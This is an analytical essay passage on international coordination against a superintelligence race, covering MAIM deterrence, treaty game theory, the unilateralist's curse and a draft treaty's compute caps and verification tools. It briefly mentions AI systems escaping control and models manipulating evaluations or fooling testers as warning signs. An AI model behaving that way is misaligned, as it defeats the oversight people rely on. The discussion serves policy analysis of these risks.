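In Tan's game, a player that fears its rival can only deploy first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, adds the option of wrecking the rival's project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

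Suppose one power begins a crash programme to build superintelligence. If it succeeds, it may dominate its rival, and if it loses control, the rival suffers as well. The rival would rather attack the project than accept either outcome, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bombing the data centres. The first power can foresee that it would spend a fortune on a project it could never finish, so it does not start. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so neither side races to build superintelligence.

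This equilibrium doesn't require either government to trust the other or to share its view of AI. A government that laughs at the idea of losing control may still fear having its data centres hacked. But the threat has to be likely to work. Write *W* for what a state would gain by finishing the project, *m* for what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, and *h* for the chance that the rival notices in time and succeeds. The state holds back if

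*hm* > (1 − *h*)*W*.

If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing and then an 80 percent chance of succeeding, *h* is 0.64, and *m* has to be at least 56 percent of *W*. The harm from losing some data centres is far less than half the value of world domination. If *h* were 0.95, *m* would only have to be about 5 percent of *W*.

The fear of losing control makes the threat of sabotage more effective. Suppose the state also sees a 10 percent chance that a finished system would escape, and considers that five times as bad as winning is good. Finishing is then worth only 0.4*W* on average, so with *h* at 0.64, *m* has to be only about 23 percent of *W* to deter the state. The threat of sabotage and the fear of losing control can therefore together deter a state that neither would deter alone.

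Critics have concentrated on *h*. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough, because chips and data centres are poor guides to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to matching the leading American companies with far less computing power. A state that misjudged its rival's progress might attack too late or for no reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to learn more from spies than from satellites. A leading AI company has thousands of employees who use phones and office chat, and it has never had to keep secrets from a foreign intelligence service. This is a fair answer for now, but it will weaken as the companies improve their security, which they have strong reasons to do anyway.

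A threat also needs a trigger. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise a project to automate AI research completely, so that AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this trigger would be hard to see and might come too late to stop the project. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja pointed out that deterrence has often worked with vague red lines, and that governments can make them clearer by talking. That is true of the Cold War, but a company can automate a little more of its research every month, which makes it harder to tell when a line has been crossed than when an army invades. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Washington and Beijing responded that autumn with a hotline for reporting incidents.

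The last worry is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that they are describing incentives states already have, not advocating attacks. They think a state can begin with quiet measures, and that the arrangement, "if carefully maintained", would discourage both escalation and dangerous projects. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

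MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI*, which is open to carefully designed deterrence, objects that states could harden their projects against hackers and saboteurs until only a missile attack would work, and that a balance resting on missile attacks would be unstable. Milder sabotage may not achieve much either. The Stuxnet worm broke roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. To hold back a rival for ten years, a state would have to sabotage its projects repeatedly while the rival's defenses improved, without any of these attacks being mistaken for the start of a wider one. MAIM might gain some months in a crisis, but it seems a poor way to keep two countries restrained for decades.

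### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes something closer to a treaty. The two countries would set aside privacy, censorship, military uses and the general speed of progress, and agree only on preventing catastrophe. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing power use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than the safeguards, each side would slow or pause certain steps of development before the dangerous capability arrived.

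Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable and costly enough that each side complies out of self-interest.

The RAND example from earlier shows how likely detection must be, and how large the penalty, to deter cheating. In that example, a country gained 1.6 by accelerating, before counting the shared harm. Suppose that a country that accelerates gets caught with probability *d* and then faces a penalty *F*. If *d* × *F* is above 1.6, each country does better by being careful even when it is certain that the other will cheat, so the pact would need no trust. If cheats have a 40 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 4. If they have a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed 16, which is more than the 10 that winning the race was worth in the example.

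It would be hard to make a superpower pay 16, especially one that had just won the race. A comparable case from Wagman's own field is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose risk group she chaired. It sets standards against money laundering that aren't binding under any treaty. It sends experts to review each country and publishes a list of those that fall short, whose banks then find it harder to do business abroad. This has led many small and middle-sized countries to act, but the Task Force has never listed the United States or China, which are both members.

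If the penalty is too small, Wagman says, restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. The proposal therefore still needs evidence of each side's restraint, even though it doesn't depend on goodwill.

The choice of warning signs makes that evidence hard to get. A foreign government might notice a jump in computing power from electricity use or chip purchases, but it could not see from outside how much research AI was doing in a rival's laboratory, or whether a model had tried to fool its testers. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see these things, though as Wagman points out, they solve the problem inside a company but not between rival states. Beijing would have no reason to believe a reassuring report from Americans working at an American company. A truthful report that AI now does most of the research could also set off the final sprint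 that Tan fears.

Wagman's pact still improves on the tacit line and the parallel rules, because an agreed warning sign would give both countries a known threshold, which the failed groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment lacked. The two governments would have to negotiate that sign, though, so the pact is itself a small common framework.

### What each side has to know

Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this partly reflects fierce opposition to the idea of America containing China's economy. He thinks Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

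Restraint is safe only when the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each government knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. In the RAND example with the shared harm at 3, a worried country holds back only if it is at least 53 percent sure that the other will too. If both governments are worried but each sees only an even chance that the other is, both accelerate, although both would have preferred to stop. They also accelerate if each is 70 percent sure that the other is worried but believes that the other still thinks the odds are even, because each then expects the other to accelerate.

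The Hugging Face break-in was public enough to help with this, but it was an American accident, which a Chinese official could blame on carelessness. Either government would find it harder to dismiss evidence from Chinese laboratories that Chinese scientists described publicly.

Each side also needs to know what the other is doing, but how much it needs to know depends on the mechanism. Parallel rules require almost no such knowledge, and in 1991 a rough idea was enough for each side. A tacit line works only if breaches are visible. Sabotage requires good spies, and Wagman's pact requires each side to see inside the other's laboratories. The more a country would lose by holding back alone, the more it needs to know about what its rival is doing. Singer considers verification tools essential when trust is so scarce, but describes the science behind them as "nascent".

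## How many actors have to take part

Most arrangements so far involve two governments or a handful of companies. So few participants could be enough to keep AI from launching a superpower's missiles, but not to stop anyone with a laptop from using AI to design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### The least careful actor, the total effort and the best effort

A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount can instead depend on the smallest contribution, as the strength of a chain depends on its weakest link, or on the largest, as when many people look for a cure and one success is enough.

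Suppose that nine AI developers each put 5 units of effort into safety and a tenth puts in 1. The total is 46, the largest effort is 5 and the smallest is 1. How much the tenth developer matters depends on which of these numbers determines the danger:

- **The smallest effort.** If one escaped superintelligence could overpower everybody, the world is only as safe as its most reckless project.
- **The total.** Each company that sells AI without safeguards adds to the number of cyberattacks. Limits that cover companies with 90 percent of the users would prevent most of the damage.
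- **The largest effort.** Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence reliably, but one laboratory could find a method and publish it for everyone.

Scott Barrett built on these distinctions in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to superintelligence and classed the technical problem of control with defending the Earth against asteroids, which one capable country could do for all. The comparison holds for finding a control method, which takes only one good laboratory. But every laboratory then has to apply the method, because publishing it protects nobody from a developer who doesn't use it.

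Hirshleifer concluded that people contribute closest to the right amount when the smallest contribution determines the outcome for everyone, and fall furthest short when the largest does. Someone whose carelessness would sink a shared boat has a selfish reason to be careful, while someone who expects a neighbour to find a cure has little reason to look for one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in the laboratory. The large groups in van Huyck's weakest-link game failed because the players doubted one another, which is a separate problem.

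### The case for covering everybody

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a halt must cover all countries. It estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the 2025 frontier, and superintelligence could be further off.

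The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued progress will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

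He describes four kinds of black ball, which differ in who would have to hold back:

| Bostrom's name for it | What goes wrong | Who has to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone at all |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful actors gain by doing something that could devastate the world | Those few actors |
| Worse global warming | Many people each gain by doing a little harm, which adds up to a disaster | A large share of those people |
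| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, so even well-coordinated actors would go ahead | Whoever would use it, but they see no reason to |

"Easy nukes" is an imaginary history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk by only about 5 to 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastating the world with a future weapon would take one such person or thousands. If the number needed could be anywhere within a range of four orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people makes a difference in only about 7.5 percent of cases.

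At present, superintelligence looks more like Bostrom's "safe first strike" than his "easy nuke", because only a few governments would have to hold back. Bostrom includes gambles with everybody's lives in the first category, and illustrates them with a variation on the Manhattan Project. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 percent chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to find out whether it would. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. There too, only a few governments would have had to hold back. If superintelligence became cheap enough to build at home, it would become an easy nuke, and far more people would have to hold back.

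### Many well-meaning developers

A large number of developers would be dangerous even if they all meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, and judges this independently, with some error. A harmful step then happens if even one of them is too optimistic about it. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly favouring a harmful step, the probability that at least one of *N* people will do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

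Suppose that releasing an AI model would be worth −1 to the world, and that developers' estimates of this value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that the release would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 29 percent with two developers, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

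The risk grows more slowly with the number of developers if they tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they use the same tests. If their errors were identical, ten developers would pose no more risk than one.

A developer can also correct for the curse. If all its competitors have decided against releasing a similar model, it should ask what they noticed that it missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when a step is as likely to be good as bad and each developer's estimate is only moderately informative. With two developers, each should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. The stricter rule would cut the chance of a mistaken release by one of four developers from 50 to about 9 percent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action for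 all kinds of agents. However, all four developers must apply the correction, and a company in a race has a motive to trust its own optimism.

The same arithmetic applies to a treaty that takes effect only if every country ratifies it. If each of ten governments has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging a good treaty to be harmful, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. People who want every country to join a treaty therefore have good reason to let it take effect before every country has joined.

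### When a few could be enough

The draft agreement does start this way, with only the United States and China, though its limits are meant to apply everywhere. The two would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is expected to attract nearly all of them, and would put sanctions on any that refuse. The agreement therefore has to bind far more countries than it needs to start.

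*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that government leaders would join a ban out of fear for their own lives once they understood the danger. If one leader disagreed, a coalition such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom could announce that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The coalition might have to use force, as the United States did when it struck Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

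That precedent shows what a strong country can do to a weaker one. Nobody could safely do the same to the United States or China, so those two would have to hold back willingly. The argument also depends on most leaders coming to see superintelligence as suicide. But according to the site, some country might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

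Katja Grace thinks the necessary group could be smaller still, consisting of the four company heads mentioned earlier and the leader of China (*An easy coordination problem?*, 2026). She points out that the four are rich, powerful and clever, and that one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She asks whether the problem is that none of them has the Chinese leader's phone number.

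Grace wrote this in April 2026. The laboratories quickly endorsed a slower pace that September, which suggests that it is indeed easy to get company leaders to agree in principle. But Grace also assumed that such people could work out how to verify an agreement, and verification seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

The argument that a small group would be enough is based on the cost of the hardware. According to the draft, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the chips in the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would cost about $3.1 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, and few people have experience training a system on that scale. The cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. With 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million, the same run would take roughly eight years.

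But a developer can come close to the frontier with much less. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of the near-frontier open-weight models of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The owner of 1,000 chips could perform that many in about four months, not counting the experiments that came before. The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling as algorithms and data improve. If it fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and the same 1,000 chips could produce it in five weeks.

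On that assumption, if the few actors who can afford a frontier system made a pact, it would be a few years before dozens of other states and companies could build what the members had given up. Controls on chips and on research into better algorithms would lengthen this period. Slower progress at the frontier would also leave followers with less to copy.

Open-weight models shorten the period in which only a few actors have to take part. They trail the best models by only some months, and once a dangerous one is public, the actors who matter include everyone who can run it. That is a much larger group than those who can train it, because running a model takes far less hardware. For a danger such as engineered pandemics, a handful of developers could be enough to prevent the catastrophe, but only if every one of them refuses to release the model. The unilateralist's curse applies here because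 any one of them can release it alone.

### Adding teams, and showing them each other's progress

Extra developers can also make the existing ones less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, so *e* measures how much the teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

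A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. At a *μ* of 2, the possible gap in skill between two teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. These are the chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
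| Only its own skill | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's skill | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When no team knows anything about its skill, each of five teams has only a one in five chance of winning, so it will seldom suffer from its own carelessness. Yet cutting corners raises its chance of winning just as much as it would with two teams. The table shows one exception, when teams know only their own skill and *μ* is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

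Knowledge usually adds to the danger too. Teams that know they are nearly level cut corners to get ahead, much as Tan feared. But if skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing, it can be safer for them to know their rivals' skill as well as their own. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own skill and 67 percent if it also knows the other's, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can be more cautious.

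This doesn't count against verification, because the teams in the model learn about each other's skill and have no agreement to verify. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They favour merging teams, which leaves fewer competitors and less hostility between them. If anything, the model understates the danger of extra teams, because in the model only the winner's system can cause a disaster, however reckless the other teams are.

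### Why big treaties tend to be weak

A country can stay out of a treaty or leave it, and there is no world government to stop it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many countries will stay in out of self-interest. Suppose there are five countries. A country that holds back loses 4 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If all five hold back, each gets 15 − 4 = 11.

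A country that leaves gets 12, because it still benefits from the restraint of the other four. The others can't credibly threaten to abandon the treaty in response, because they would get 12 − 4 = 8 each by carrying on and nothing by abandoning it. For the same reasons, a country would also leave a treaty of four or three. Only a treaty between two countries is stable, because if either left, the other would give up as well. The two members get 2 each, and the three outsiders get 6 each for doing nothing.

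Now suppose that there are 150 countries, and that each country that holds back loses 149 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all of them hold back, each gains 150 − 149 = 1. If one left, the other 149 would each gain 149 − 149 = 0 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain too. This treaty can keep every country in, but it leaves each one only slightly better off than no treaty would.

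Barrett concludes that full cooperation among many countries can sustain itself only when the total gains are small. Countries can also get everybody to join a treaty by asking little of each member. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett describes the choice as between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. Karp and Simon (2012) object that this pessimism about large coalitions comes from the particular formulas economists had used, and identify conditions under which a large coalition can last even when the gains are large.

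Real treaties fit the pattern fairly well. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, compares several. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) banned the hunting of fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped them out. The countries with breeding grounds shared their catch with the others, and any member could end the treaty if another broke it. By contrast, the International Plant Protection Convention had 81 signatories and required them to do little more than set up a national office to inspect and certify plants.

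Barrett's five-country treaty collapses because the danger depends on total effort, so each country's restraint is still worth something after another has left. If one reckless project is enough for disaster, the remaining members gain nothing by holding back after someone leaves, so their threat to resume is believable. If the five countries each get the benefit of 15 only when all of them hold back, a deserter would cut every country's net benefit, including its own, from 11 to zero. No country would leave unless it expected to gain more than 11 by racing. A treaty against superintelligence could therefore be both large and deep if every government shares the fear, but a single government that doesn't could cause the whole treaty to collapse.

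### How the Montreal Protocol kept everybody in

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. It was easy to start because the United States stood to gain even if no other country acted. FAO cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that, in that case, the measures would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and keep factories from moving to places without a ban.

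Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits two provisions for the Montreal Protocol's wide participation. Rich members covered poorer members' costs of complying, and had put $2.27 billion into a fund for this by July 2007. Members also agreed not to trade in the banned chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. A country does better to join such a treaty once most of its trading partners have, so joining becomes like a stag hunt with many players.

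Trade sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, so threats to impose them are hard to believe. This threat was believable because if members had kept trading with outsiders, production would have moved abroad and undone the members' own efforts. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about whether they had mainly wanted to raise participation or to stop industry from moving.

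The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such provision. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was emitting 30 percent more than its target in 2005. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess, plus another 30 percent of it, in the next period. But because its new target needed its agreement, it could insist on a generous one.

For AI, the natural equivalent would be to deny advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to countries outside an agreement. If careless developers could escape the limits by moving abroad, members would have a strong reason to carry out the threat, even though their chip makers would lose sales. The threat would work best against countries that have to import their chips. It would have little effect on the United States, or on China if it made enough of its own, so those two would need other reasons to join.

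Coordination on AI is harder than it was on ozone for two reasons. The companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements, but no substitute for superintelligence offers companies or militaries what it might. The ozone layer could also survive a few small countries ignoring the treaty, because the damage depended on total emissions. A treaty against superintelligence could not safely leave out even one country able to build it, and an embargo cannot remove the chips and open-weight models that country already has.

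## What a comprehensive agreement would have to contain

Countries that all decided to stop short of superintelligence would still have to agree on what to ban, how to check on one another and when to lift the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers these questions with a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The paper presents its numbers as best guesses, and one of its main assumptions is already outdated.

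### What the draft would ban

The main limit is on the number of computing operations used in training, the process that sets a model's parameters. This limit substitutes for one on what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Anyone may go ahead without a report or permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer opens its code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
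| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, if the run further trains an existing model | Banned |

Developers already train models well above this ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, and people could keep using them under the agreement. A technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine, but the United States and China would each hold a veto over it.

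The drafters left existing models in use because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They added that once models could do a large part of AI development, an agreement would have to restrict how people use them as well as how companies train them. Amodei's remark in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen suggests this point has arrived or is very close. By the draft's reasoning, an agreement signed now would therefore need limits on use. The drafters expected such limits to be more invasive and were unsure how hard it would be to monitor what people do with a model.

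### Why it also limits research

A ceiling on operations limits AI's abilities only while the number of operations needed for a given ability stays the same. The draft lets anybody keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. According to its calculations, 16 chips running efficiently would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But if the operations needed for a given ability keep falling by about two-thirds a year, three years from now the same chips could match today's two-year run in 27 days. A single invention can also reduce the operations needed by as much as several ordinary years of progress. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut them by a factor of about seven.

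The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites, where inspectors might miss it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay legal. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list.

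The drafters dislike this part of their plan but see no way around it. It would be hard to draw the line, because a method that lets a drug-discovery system learn from less data might let a general-purpose system do the same. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 offers some precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

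### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is built on a shared interest but provides for no routine inspections to check that its members comply. Those members, now 189 countries, promise never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. They had good selfish reasons to promise this, since an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin,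 then Russia's president, later admitted that the country had broken the treaty (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The Soviet leaders went ahead despite the common danger, evidently believing that they could keep the weapons under control. Fear of the other side also played a part. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist in the programme, later recalled being convinced that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact given up its offensive programme in 1969, and inspections might have shown him that.

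They might also have missed the Soviet weapons, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb. A large AI data centre is much easier to detect than a fermenter, but a better training algorithm is harder to detect than either. Governments would also be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, because few of them think they can do without AI, whereas a country with thousands of nuclear warheads can do without anthrax.

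### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. It would update its register of them every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies would keep ownership, and large data centres could stay where they are. The drafters expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they expect finding the smallest clusters to take about two years, much longer than the 120 days the treaty text allows.

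New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production if this failed. They also expect chips in declared buildings to stay under control, because somebody can cut the power as a last resort. In their analysis, the search for hidden chips fails first. As the cluster needed to do harm gets smaller, more ordinary buildings could contain one.

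Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, illustrate the gap. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments should do much better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. But satellites reliably spot only facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 16 chips draw about 16 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply.

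Hiding a small share of the chips would be enough to cheat. If one percent of those 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, each was as fast as an H100, and somebody could link them efficiently, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour and a half and 10²⁶ in six days. Linking chips across many sites would slow them down, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as a precaution, that the slowdown will soon be very small. Some hidden stock probably exists already. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

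### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to tell permitted computing jobs from forbidden ones. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because no army wants foreign inspectors to study how its drones make decisions.

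The available methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large data centres are and roughly how hard they are working | In use, but unreliable for small sites |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | In use, but blind to private data centres |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works when the operator cooperates; nobody has tested it thoroughly against disguise |
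| Inspectors, interviews and informants | Undeclared sites and secret research | Quick to set up, but people can lie, err or leak |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran, without revealing the data | Built into some current chips, but perhaps not secure against a great power |
| Recording devices on the network | A fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a cluster | At the design stage; perhaps months of focused work to build |
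| Meters built into the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread |

Much of the table is based on Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 tools and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise predicts that most methods will need years of research before they can be used. Ansari adds that chip production may not stay concentrated in so few companies for that long.

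Classifying jobs shows why one tool is seldom enough. In tests that Ansari cites, software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If it errs 5 percent of the time in each direction, and 10 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs are illegal training runs, it would flag nine or ten of those along with about 500 legal ones. Inspectors would need another way to tell them apart, and an operator who wanted to cheat would try to disguise training as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for clues in the electric current that a chip draws. It cites recordings of Nvidia chips in which training is hidden inside work that the operator declared as serving users.

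Inspectors could also limit the hardware so that it cannot train models well. With 2025 algorithms, chips training a model have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. The draft suggests slow network cables, which would let a cluster run old models but not train new ones. A new training method that needed less communication would make the slow cables ineffective, which is another reason for the limits on research.

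The most ambitious idea would let a country prove what it had computed without showing anyone its secrets. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, it would work like this:

1. A device on the network makes a short code, a kind of fingerprint, from all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code.
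2. Later, the operator sends the actual programs and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. A computer there makes the fingerprint again. If it matches, the operator has handed over the real data.
4. Software that both countries have approved checks the data against the rules and reports only whether the operator complied.

This needs a device that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues favour putting it outside the AI chip, because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither country could rule out a hidden back door. A simpler device could be made in an older factory that both countries watch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for one. Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre.

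A smaller version already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organisations without any of them seeing the others' data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips. Harack thinks companies and regulators could adopt the method at scale today, but is not confident it would withstand a determined American or Chinese attempt to break it.

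Spot checks are likely to expose a secret training run on declared chips. Suppose inspectors rerun one declared job in every hundred, chosen at random, and a secret training run requires the operator to falsify 300 jobs. The operator's chance of escaping every check is about 5 percent. Spot checks don't work on undeclared chips, because inspectors have no declared jobs to rerun.

Secret research leaves even less to inspect, so the draft relies on the people involved. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad with their family. The Soviet case suggests that informants can uncover violations that satellites miss, though in that case it took until 1989. The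 plan also depends on the research needing many people, because a government that could give the work to AI agents on hidden chips would have far fewer employees who might defect.

An agreement would not have to wait for better verification tools, because the draft has a crude fallback. Owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine. Better verification would mostly make a ban less disruptive, by letting hospitals and offices keep AI services that would otherwise have to shut down. That matters a great deal for whether governments would sign.

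### When somebody breaks the rules

A member that suspects another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the draft requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own site. The draft also calls for each of the two to run its own intelligence effort, and a veto would look suspicious. Still, the veto is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other.

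The deadlines are short because AI moves fast. A country facing a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises members to hack an illegal project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly and state what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

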